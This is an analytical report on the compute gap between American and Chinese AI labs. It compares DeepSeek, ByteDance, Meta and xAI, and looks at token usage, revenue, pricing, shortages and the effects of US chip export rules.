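Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, put more weight on judgement. He said that Chinese teams excel at getting the most out of few chips, but that "what's still missing is a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". He was the most optimistic of the speakers and thought the leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. Others at the event put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind in that time below 20%. Yao's conditions for a Chinese lead included better domestic chips, wider use of AI by businesses and more resources for basic research.

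Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, linked the problem to the pressure to keep delivering products, which he thought left young researchers too little room for breakthroughs. He also warned that the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies have many models they have not released. Denain and Wu's method would count the training of such models in the 90% of OpenAI's research spending that did not go to final runs. Some of the spending that looks like experimentation could therefore have gone to finished models that no public benchmark has measured.

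## Company comparisons: DeepSeek, ByteDance and Meta

A firm's total compute does not by itself determine the quality of its models. ByteDance probably uses more AI chips than any other Chinese company, but the top Chinese models on the main international indices come from smaller labs. Meta has trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since at least 2025, despite owning one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world. DeepSeek became the best-known AI lab in China with a small fraction of either firm's chips.

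### DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Most other figures for its chips come from the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors, which began to circulate in July 2026. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* dates the meeting to 20 May and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript is authentic.

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-generation chips (the family that includes the H100). It also had 16,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips. If the first figure does not already include these, the total is about 30,000 H100 equivalents at Liang's ratio of four to one. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that larger internet companies received more Huawei chips. Liang said they needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

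OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, 55 to 85 times as much as DeepSeek, depending on whether the Huawei chips are extra. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of 18 to 20 months, but CAISI measured a lag of eight months for V4 Pro. DeepSeek therefore did much better than its total compute would predict, even if it rented chips that the transcript leaves out.

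By then, DeepSeek was limited more by chip supply than by money. It had just raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), 20 billion of it from Liang, according to *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a version of the transcript published by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Liang said the purchasing team would have done superbly if it spent 20 billion yuan during the year, because so few chips were for sale at a reasonable price.

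DeepSeek uses its chips for fewer purposes than its larger rivals do. Liang ruled out video and 3D generation because he saw no connection between them and general intelligence, and he had considered closing the consumer chatbot. The company began with a few dozen people and set them no performance targets. In Fortune (2025), Liang said anyone with a good idea could use the training clusters at any time. In the 2026 transcript, he said the company had grown enough to need formal departments, but assigned work still took up no more than half of each employee's time, and the rest was free for research if compute was available.

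The shortage still affects how researchers spend their time. The Low Down, a newsletter that published a partial translation of the transcript, quotes Liang as saying that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data because the company could not afford as much expert annotation as American labs buy. He also said that exploratory research "needs very few" chips and depends mainly on ideas. But elsewhere in the transcript he said that Chinese researchers have less experience because the chip shortage limits how many experiments they can run. Both can be true if researchers need few chips to find ideas but many to test them at scale.

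### From V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek built every model between V3 and V4, including R1, on V3's design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The next design took 16 months. Qu's *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* recounts that DeepSeek repeatedly postponed it while Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance kept releasing models. The compute figures for V4 below follow from the six-operations rule and the 32 to 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train each V4 model.

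| Model | Release | Parameters | Active per token | Pre-training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | About 3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | – |

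V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3. That is growth of a little over twofold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs worldwide. At V3's rate of compute per GPU-hour, the run would have taken about 8 million GPU-hours, or 17 days on 20,000 chips. DeepSeek probably had fewer chips when it trained the model, but the final run alone can hardly explain the 16-month wait between the two models. Experiments, failed attempts, reinforcement learning or the move to Huawei's software may have taken up the time. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but finds no proof that it used them for pre-training.

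V4-Pro matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, although GPT-5 took nearly seven times as much compute, by a speculative estimate. If efficiency improves threefold a year, eight months of progress would halve the compute needed, and distillation, unusual skill or an error in the GPT-5 estimate would have to explain the remaining factor of about three. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the remaining factor is only 1.5.

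At its release, V4-Pro led the open-weight models on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, 19 rating points ahead of GLM-5.1 and 70 ahead of Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's own results, which Mint's *DeepSeek is back* reprints, V4-Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 in programming contests (a rating of 3,206 to 3,168) but behind it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working with tools (67.9% to 75.1%). Liang's estimates to investors ranged from six months to two years behind, with a twentieth of the American compute. He was explaining why DeepSeek needed more chips, so he had little reason to play down the gap.

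In July DeepSeek released an updated version of its smaller model, V4-Flash, with the same size and design but more post-training. By DeepSeek's account, it beat the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests, although its pre-training had used only a quarter as much compute. This suggests that three months of post-training can outweigh a fourfold difference in pre-training compute. V4-Pro had not yet had the same additional post-training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a larger pre-training run.

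In September DeepSeek (2026) replaced V4-Pro, sending its users' requests to the new V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. The design of V4.1-Flash reflects a shortage of inference compute. It uses only 8 billion parameters to read each token, which saves compute when an agent rereads the same files and instructions many times. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, concluded that early outside tests supported the model's value for money more than its claim to an outright lead. In October Artificial Analysis gave V4.1-Flash 32 points, 14 below Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek, which had almost matched the American leaders on Arena in early 2025, now trailed another Chinese lab.

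### ByteDance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin, spent about $25 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. That was more than twice Tencent's 79.2 billion yuan (about $11 billion). ByteDance was considering spending up to US$70 billion in 2026, which the headline gives as $89 billion in Singapore dollars.

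That plan had grown quickly. In January, Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026) reported a preliminary budget of 160 billion yuan. By May, The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* put the figure for AI infrastructure at over 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. The article attributes part of the increase to higher memory chip prices, so the budget has probably grown faster than the compute it pays for. Even $70 billion would be less than 40% of the average that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend, though data centres cost less to build in China.

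Znews' *Công ty mẹ TikTok chi 14 tỷ USD cho Nvidia*, citing the Financial Times, puts ByteDance's expected spending on Nvidia chips at 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2025 and 100 billion in 2026. At the roughly $18,000 per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, $12 billion would buy about 670,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese developers. The real number is probably lower, because any H20s ByteDance bought cost far more per H100e. The 2026 figure depended on American permission to sell the H200, an improved H100. Still, the planned spending on Nvidia chips alone was five times what Liang hoped DeepSeek could spend.

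Much of ByteDance's capacity is abroad. It has a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, and ChinaTalk calls the Oracle cluster in Johor the biggest variable in its estimate of rented chips. This overseas capacity makes ByteDance vulnerable to changes in American rules. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (December 2026) reported that ByteDance was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to its own chips and those of Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer.

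Besides AI research, ByteDance uses these chips to recommend videos on TikTok and Douyin, serve its cloud customers and run Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, which has over 300 million monthly users. More than 1,000 employees work on the company's own chips, one of which is meant to match the H20 at a lower cost. The H20 is mainly useful for serving users, so ByteDance evidently expects to need a lot of serving capacity.

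ByteDance's research is also broader than DeepSeek's. Its Seed models include text models and video models such as Seedance, and they support video editors, coding tools and agents. Liang rejected video generation for DeepSeek even though he considered it a good business. ByteDance already has the apps and users to profit from it.

Still, no Seed model has led the Chinese field on the main international tests. Moonshot had the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026 and on Arena in November, and Alibaba led the Chinese models on Arena's ranking for building web pages. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article claims that no serious researcher would rate DeepSeek above Doubao, which the reader says ByteDance built without distillation. The claim is unsupported, but ByteDance was not among the companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September.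 If Seed did learn less from American models, it went without help that smaller labs had, and its lower rank would be a poor measure of its research.

### Meta

Meta also makes its money from feeds and advertising. According to Epoch AI, it has no cloud division and so does not rent chips to other developers, but it uses large amounts of compute to choose posts and advertisements. Some of the systems involved, such as its GEM model, are now large transformers. Meta credits AI with recent growth in its advertising business. Although it owns a huge stock of chips, it also rents compute from Google and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company.

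Its AI lab still had plenty of compute. Epoch's estimate of the lab's compute at the end of 2025 is more than a third of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all Chinese developers.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, three months after R1, and developers were disappointed. A variant tuned for conversation had ranked near the top of Arena, but the published version ranked far lower. That summer Meta reorganised its research. It paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. DeepSeek's core researchers, by contrast, were labelling data themselves. Meta also recruited researchers from rival labs with exceptionally large pay offers.

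Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, followed in April 2026. It was much stronger than Llama 4, but neither it nor later versions of Muse have taken the lead. In the autumn of 2026 the top American models on Artificial Analysis's index and on Arena came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Meta's recovery is the closest case here to a before-and-after comparison, because the company stayed the same while the leadership and much of the team changed. Better people and a clearer organisation probably helped, but how much is unknown, because Meta's compute also grew during that year and the whole field was improving.

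### xAI as a check

Some of Meta's and ByteDance's results could reflect how many chips their other businesses use. xAI, now SpaceXAI, helps to separate that explanation from the others. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch. It also used an unusually large amount of compute for its final training runs, so its chips were clearly used to train its models.

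If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 ECI points, Grok 4's much larger training run should have put it about 10 points ahead of GPT-5. Grok 4 instead scored nearly 3 points lower, which is about 13 points below the expected score, or almost a year of progress at the frontier.

The larger training run also explains little of the gain from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 1.4 times as much compute, which would add 2 points at the same slope, but it scored almost 9 points higher. The rest of the gain probably came from much greater use of reinforcement learning.

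Compute did let xAI catch up quickly. The company was founded in 2023, and within about two years its models were within a few points of the best. Few other newcomers have come so close so fast, though DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, did.

### Why more chips did not bring better models

Feeds and advertising use a lot of compute, but they cannot fully explain why Meta's models were weak in 2025. Google also runs recommendation systems, a search engine and one of the largest clouds, yet Google DeepMind still had enough compute to build some of the best models. Meta's lab had about five-sixths as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, a difference that would account for less than a month of lag. The cause must therefore lie mostly elsewhere, unless the lab had a much smaller share of Meta's chips when it trained Llama 4. Feeds and advertising are a more plausible explanation for ByteDance,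 which has less compute than Meta and a chatbot that serves so many people, but ByteDance does not publish how it divides its chips.

Revenue from these other uses also pays for the chips. ByteDance planned to cover much of its 2026 spending with its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. A company without a feed or a cloud business has to raise the money from investors, as DeepSeek eventually did, or earn it by selling access to its models.

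Research choices explain more of the differences between these firms. xAI got ordinary results from very large training runs, while DeepSeek refined a small model until it outperformed a larger one. The quality of such choices depends partly on staff, and Meta's hiring shows how highly it valued skilled staff. When asked about American pay offers of $100 million, Liang pointed out that salaries were still a small part of American spending compared with compute. He thought there was almost no gap in raw talent between the two countries, but that Chinese researchers had less experience because they had fewer chips.

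Organisation is harder to judge. DeepSeek's lack of deadlines and performance targets appeals to researchers, and its founder, Liang, called the stability of his team the company's only core interest. But DeepSeek was organised in much the same way when R1 nearly matched the leading American models as when V4 arrived late and trailed them, so its organisation can't explain why its rank changed, though it may explain why good researchers stay. Almost all the evidence also comes from Liang, who was presenting his company to investors.

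Chance deserves more weight than it usually gets, because each firm releases few flagship models. Suppose that one flagship in three disappoints for unforeseeable reasons, such as a data flaw that appears only at full scale. A firm that releases one flagship a year would then have about a 70% chance of at least one disappointment in three years. On that assumption, a single weak Llama model is little evidence of how well Meta manages research.

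DeepSeek's success may also be partly luck. Several dozen teams in China have tried to build large models, and people study DeepSeek because it did well. Even if many small labs were equally skilled, the luckiest would look unusually efficient. DeepSeek's repeated inventions, including compressed memory and sparse attention, make it unlikely that luck explains all of its success, but selection may still make the firm look more efficient than it is.

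### Necessary for the lead, but not sufficient

Among the five American labs whose compute use Epoch estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the most compute at the end of 2025. They also had the leading models in the autumn of 2026. If compute and capability ranks were unrelated, the chance of the same three labs leading in both would be one in ten. This is modest evidence that more compute leads to better models, but some of the influence is from capability to compute. Good models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, as Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows.

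No lab with DeepSeek's resources has taken the overall lead. DeepSeek came closest in early 2025, when reasoning models were new and needed little compute for reinforcement learning. Having as much compute as the largest American labs therefore seems necessary to lead under present methods, but it is clearly not sufficient, as Meta and xAI show. Liang attributed all the visible differences between Chinese and American labs, including those in talent, to compute. The records of Meta and xAI suggest that he overstated his case.

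The exceptions are also better evidence about firms than about countries. The capability gap compares the best American model with the best Chinese one, so the United States keeps its lead as long as one of its labs succeeds. If each of five well-supplied labs independently had a 40% chance of producing a leading model in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 92%. Real labs share methods and staff, so their failures are partly connected and the true figure is lower. Even so, Meta's bad year had very little effect on the American lead, because three other American labs had better models.

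China also needs only one lab to succeed, and it has more labs trying than the United States. Liang complained that China had too many and spread its resources too thinly. He counted perhaps three serious developers of base models in the United States.

Liang's argument for fewer labs is probably right, though it depends on how much luck and skill vary between labs. Suppose a model's score rises 12 ECI points with each tenfold increase in compute and also varies randomly. If ten labs share a country's compute instead of three, each has 30% as much, which lowers its score by about 6 points. But the best of ten random draws is on average 0.7 standard deviations higher than the best of three, so ten labs would produce the better top model only if the standard deviation were above about 9 points. With that much variation, a 13-point shortfall like Grok 4's would be unremarkable. Grok 4 is an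 unusually bad case, so the typical variation is probably smaller. Open publication weakens Liang's argument, because the other Chinese labs can quickly adopt whatever the most successful one discovers.

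## Usage records: where the compute gap shows in deployment

A lab with few chips can score well on benchmarks but be unable to serve everyone who wants its model. Lennart Heim based an argument on this in April 2025, three months after R1 was released, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reprints it.

Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with one production line can make as good a product as a competitor with ten, but it makes fewer units and pays more for each. Chinese labs can likewise put enough chips into one project to train a competitive model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. He expects the shortage to limit how many Chinese firms can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them.

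He also describes AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on the compute available to run them. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could employ ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself, even if Chinese models were just as good. (His own figures, 77% of the world's compute for the United States and 12% for China, give a ratio closer to six.)

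Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, they did not, but his argument doesn't depend on that prediction. If Chinese models are worse, American virtual employees are more capable as well as more numerous, which increases the American advantage.

### How many agents a fleet can run

Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips, running V4-Pro, could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day in theory, and 3.1 to 4.8 trillion after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. At the adjusted rate, each chip would handle 190 to 300 million tokens a day, or about 2,200 to 3,500 a second. These figures include both input and output tokens.

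The number of users the fleet can serve depends on how many tokens each one uses. During a shopping festival in November 2026, Alibaba sold 100,000 monthly memberships of its office assistant QwenWork, which together included about 2 trillion tokens, according to Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). That is 20 million tokens per member per month, or about 670,000 a day. At that rate, the fleet could serve between 4.6 and 7.2 million members.

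Agents that work without pause use far more tokens. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds and reads 50,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier results at each step, it processes 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. The same 16,000 chips could run only 7,200 to 11,100 of these agents. A company with ten times as many chips could run 72,000 to 111,000. It could also run the same number of agents as its rival and give each one ten times the tokens, for longer reasoning or for ten attempts at every task.

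Nationally, too, China would run short of compute as use becomes heavier. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026. Giving each of them the QwenWork allowance would take about 470 trillion tokens a day. On Cunningham's figures, that would need 1.6 to 2.4 million Ascend chips, or roughly 0.8 to 1.2 million H100e, less than half of ChinaTalk's median estimate of the compute held by all Chinese developers. If instead 1% of those users each ran one agent continuously, the load would be about 3,000 trillion tokens a day and need 5 to 8 million H100e, two to three times ChinaTalk's estimate. The rest of the world could handle that load with less than half of its chips.

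These figures are only illustrations. Developers can store text that the model has already processed and reuse it at the next step, which might cut the compute an agent needs several-fold, while a larger model would increase it. But the figures suggest that Heim's argument depends on how people use AI. China's stock of compute is enough to give everyone a chatbot or a modest office assistant, but it runs out quickly if agents work around the clock.

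### Tokens processed per day

Official Chinese totals for daily token use come from the National Data Administration, as reported by TechNode (2025) and Cheng's *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (2026). The June 2026 total comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, whose report Global Times summarises in *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). ByteDance's totals for its Doubao models come from Caixin Global (2025), TechNode (2025), CGTN (2026) and 李's *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (2026).

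| Date | All of China, tokens a day | ByteDance's Doubao, tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 trillion | – |
| May 2024 | – | 0.12 trillion |
| June 2025 | Over 30 trillion | – |
| October 2025 | – | Over 30 trillion |
| December 2025 | 100 trillion | Over 50 trillion |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | Over 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | About 500 trillion | Over 180 trillion |

Growth is enormous on any reading, but the columns do not fit together well. Doubao would have made up about 86% of all Chinese use in March 2026, which is implausible because Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek also serve millions of people. CAICT describes its June figure as nearly four times the December level, which implies more than 125 trillion in December rather than the official 100 trillion. The apparent jump from 140 to 500 trillion in three months is therefore probably due in part to a change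 of definition.

Token counts can differ by a factor of ten depending on what they include. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives the official 2025 total as 21.1 quadrillion. The market research firm IDC counted only 1,944 trillion, less than a tenth as many, because it covered only models that outside customers rent on public clouds. 世界新聞網's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* (2026) reports that ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, had 49.5% of that market. That is about 2.6 trillion tokens a day, but ByteDance's Doubao was processing more than 30 trillion a day by October. Most of ByteDance's tokens therefore seem to come from outside the public cloud market, most likely from its own apps.

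American companies publish even less. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's developer interface handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40% more than a quarter earlier. That is 46 trillion a day, about a quarter of Doubao's June total, but it excludes Google's search engine and the Gemini app, which has a billion users. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) describes Volcano Engine as the third company in the world to pass 100 trillion a day. The first two were presumably Google and OpenAI, so ByteDance was processing tokens on something like the scale of the American leaders in March 2026, and these records show no sign of a tenfold gap.

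Token counts, however, are a poor measure of work. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Ascend chips could in theory process 24 trillion tokens a day with the small V4-Flash, 3.5 times as many as with V4-Pro. Two companies with equal compute could therefore report very different token volumes. The number of tokens per task varies too. Alibaba says its Qwen4-Max uses nearly half as many tokens per attempt in agent tests and scores higher, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. If customers' tasks stayed the same, Alibaba's token count would fall by nearly half and its chips could serve almost twice as many people.

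### What OpenRouter measures

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between different companies' models, publishes weekly token counts that many articles cite as proof of Chinese success. In the week of 19 to 25 October 2026, Chinese models processed 93.5 trillion tokens there and American models 22.5 trillion, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. Chinese models had led for 26 weeks in a row. Evli (2026), a fund manager citing Bloomberg, puts Chinese models' share at about 20% in June 2025 and 48% a year later.

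OpenRouter's total for that October week was 188 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion a day, a little under 60% of what Google handles for developers directly. Its users care enough about price or variety to go through a marketplace, while large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic probably buy directly or from a cloud provider. Free offers also raise the counts, and the third most used model that week was a free version of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. The ranking is good evidence that cost-conscious developers like Chinese models, which Fortune (2026) calls far superior on price, but weak evidence about total use.

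### Revenue and prices

The compute gap is much easier to see in revenue. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI. China's six leading firms earn about a tenth as much, even by a broad Epoch AI count that includes consumer apps, model access, projects for companies and governments, licensing fees, and indirect income from cloud services and advertising. The specialist labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai earn much less, on the order of a billion dollars according to Evli.

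Price differences alone could produce most of the tenfold revenue gap, so it supports Heim less directly than it seems to. CAICT found that the average Chinese price, adjusted for different billing methods, was 13.46 yuan in 2026, while typical new models abroad averaged about 117.8 yuan on the same basis, or 8.7 times as much. If the American side earns ten times as much at 8.7 times the price, it sells only about 15% more tokens. This calculation is crude because much revenue comes from subscriptions and Chinese firms also sell abroad, but it roughly agrees with the token records. Revenue therefore can't measure how much work each side's chips do.

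Low Chinese prices have several causes. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes a market in which suppliers attract customers with free or very cheap models and earn their money on cloud services and projects. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that text and chat services bring in little revenue inside China, though video generation sells, and that growth now comes from demand abroad. Doubao's app had more than 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026 but earned less than a million yuan a day, or under 0.005 yuan per user, mostly from shopping commissions, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost cited in 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

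Publishing model weights also holds prices down. If Moonshot or DeepSeek charged much more for an open-weight model, another company could host the same model and charge less. American labs keep their best models closed, so they don't face this competition.

But compute and quality also affect prices. According to media reports, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra and about half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Customers pay the higher prices because they expect the stronger models to finish more of their tasks. Firms with spare chips are also best placed to fight a price war. Average Chinese prices nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026 while use tripled, so demand had probably begun to exceed supply.

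### Shortages on both sides

DeepSeek gave the clearest sign of a compute shortage in November 2026. From the middle of the month, it set a daily quota for users of its free app and website, limited each message to about 40,000 characters and blocked them from continuing conversations that had been idle for a week. Some notices to users cited insufficient computing power, according to unwire.hk's *傳 DeepSeek 算力告急限流 對話閒置7日不再支援 另設每日限額 易彈繁忙* (2026). Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some users hit the quota in less than two hours and others lost old conversations after only 72 hours.

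DeepSeek had already limited rapid repeat requests on its free service in May and stopped file uploads in one mode. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) describes those rules as aimed mainly at people who used automated programs to exploit free access, and the November quota as the first real limit on ordinary users. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek因算力不足限縮使用 長對話、每日額度雙雙受限* reports eight service interruptions between the start of October and mid-November. It also reports 99.46% availability for the V4.1-Flash developer interface from August to October, or about 12 hours of downtime.

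OpenRouter's figures suggest that the load on DeepSeek grew about tenfold between July and mid-November. In July, Cunningham counted about 1.1 trillion tokens a day going through OpenRouter to DeepSeek's leading models. In the week to 15 November, two versions of V4.1-Flash processed 74.7 trillion, or 10.7 trillion a day. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips running mostly small models could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, so this traffic alone would have used most of the fleet's capacity, before counting DeepSeek's own app. However, other companies also host DeepSeek's models and may have handled some of the traffic, and V4.1-Flash needs less compute than its predecessor to process input text. unwire.hk rightly cautions that OpenRouter's numbers cannot prove what caused the limits.

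According to OhmyNews, DeepSeek moved the compute it saved to paying developers. A company that earns nothing from its free users has good reason to do this whenever chips are scarce, so the quota on free users shows that DeepSeek had less capacity than it wanted, but not how much less.

American firms, including Anthropic, have also run short of compute. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon with limited capacity in the autumn of 2026. Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was working to add more. A shortage therefore shows only that demand exceeds supply at the current price. But Google's shortage differed from DeepSeek's in size and kind. Google was rationing its newest model while a billion people used its app, whereas DeepSeek had to limit free conversations with a small model designed to be cheap to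 run.

### Chinese models on foreign chips

Heim thought that scarce compute would also limit China's influence abroad by preventing it from offering AI services to other countries on a large scale. Open-weight models weaken this argument. A company in Brazil or Germany can run Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips rented from an American cloud, without using any chips in China. Chinese models can therefore keep spreading worldwide however few chips China has.

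His main claim still holds, because it concerns who can run large numbers of agents rather than who trained them. If an American firm runs ten thousand copies of a Chinese model on American chips, those virtual employees work for the American firm. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, an article from January 2026, explains that the labs that make open models also earn little from them, because large firms often run the models on their own infrastructure.

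The gap between Chinese and Nvidia chips is also smaller in deployment than in training. In Cunningham's system model, Nvidia's GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950DT in inference and eight to ten times in training. The GB300 counts as about five Ascends in H100e, so H100e counts understate the Ascend's value for serving users by a factor of about 1.6. Applying that factor to all 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips would raise ChinaTalk's total for China from 2.8 million to about 3.3 million H100e and lower the rest of the world's lead from about six to one to about five to one. This adjustment is generous to China because many of these chips are older models such as the Ascend 910C, which uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT. It also ignores that H100e counts undervalue Nvidia's newest systems.

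### How deployment feeds back into training

Serving users takes chips away from research in the short run, but it can also help a lab build its next model, most obviously by bringing in revenue. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute took over half of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. It also found that their expenses were two to three times their revenue, so investors had to cover the difference.

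The American leaders have since come to rely less on investors. The Decoder reports that 34 AI start-ups earn close to $80 billion a year, that OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of it, and that the two together lose more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. Their revenue of about $71 billion covers roughly 70% of their spending, whereas revenue at MiniMax and Z.ai covered a third to a half. Having more customers lets the American labs buy more chips, which in turn lets them serve more customers.

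According to OhmyNews, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in outside funding in June 2026 and about 100 billion in October, roughly $22 billion in all, and plans to spend the largest part on its own data centre. The Asia Society notes that the company is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Outside funding can replace revenue for as long as investors and the state are patient, but, as Liang told his investors, it doesn't guarantee a supply of chips.

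User data is a less certain benefit. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that China is betting on wide adoption, which would bring data for later models, influence over technical standards and customers who depend on Chinese technology. Real use can show a developer which tasks people want done and where a model fails. But if the number of users determined model quality, ByteDance's Doubao models should be the best in China, and none has led the main international tests.

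The kind of use may matter more for training than the amount. The Decoder attributes Anthropic's rise past OpenAI in revenue largely to its coding tools. Coding sessions are probably more useful for training than casual conversation, because programmers give a model long tasks and can check the results by running the code. Chinese labs lose some of this benefit when they publish their models openly, because a lab cannot see what users do with its model on someone else's servers.

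Training also uses inference compute, because reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating attempts. For example, if a lab trains an agent on a million tasks, with 16 attempts at each and a million tokens read and written per attempt, it has to process 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend chips would need 3.3 to 5.2 days to do this and could not serve users during that time. A lab with ten times the capacity would need 8 to 12 hours. Over a few months of training, with many rounds of attempts, the smaller lab has to choose between fewer rounds, shorter tasks and fewer users.

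Huawei's chips are well suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, since separate copies of a model can do this without exchanging data at every step. Chinese labs can therefore expand reinforcement learning more easily than pre-training. They still have to find the capacity, though, and CAICT forecasts that inference will make up 70.5% of China's AI computing load in 2026. ChinaTalk assumes in its demand estimate that chips serving users work about 55% of the time, so a lab could use idle ones to generate training data at night. That spare capacity will shrink if customers leave agents running overnight.

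## Before and after: what followed when China's access to chips changed

The United States has changed the rules on Chinese access to AI chips five times: in October 2022, October 2023, April 2025, the winter of 2025–26 and November 2026. Each change is a rough natural experiment. If chip supply determines how far Chinese models trail US models, the lag should grow some time after the rules tighten and shrink some time after they loosen.

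### What each rule left on sale

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, barred chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800, which ChinaTalk describes as barely downgraded. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the export rules, closed this loophole on 17 October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced its link-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's arithmetic speed relative to its size. The new test ruled out the A800 and H800, so Nvidia replaced them with the H20. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025.

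The purchases in this table come from ChinaTalk, and the lags from Epoch AI's and CAISI's measurements.

| Period | Best Nvidia chips on legal sale in China | Number bought | H100e | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | – |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 | At least 7 months by the end |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 | 14 months in May 2024, about 4 in January 2025 |
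| April to December 2025 | H20, restricted | – | – | 4 months or more |
| December 2025 to November 2026 | H200, with a licence | Few, if any | – | 4 to 8 months |

The amount of computing power that Chinese firms legally bought from abroad barely changed after the October 2023 rule. They bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in the year before it and about 160,000 a year afterwards, counting a few chips from AMD. But the later purchases were mostly Nvidia's H20, which is good at serving users and poor at training, so the supply of new legal training chips from abroad almost stopped.

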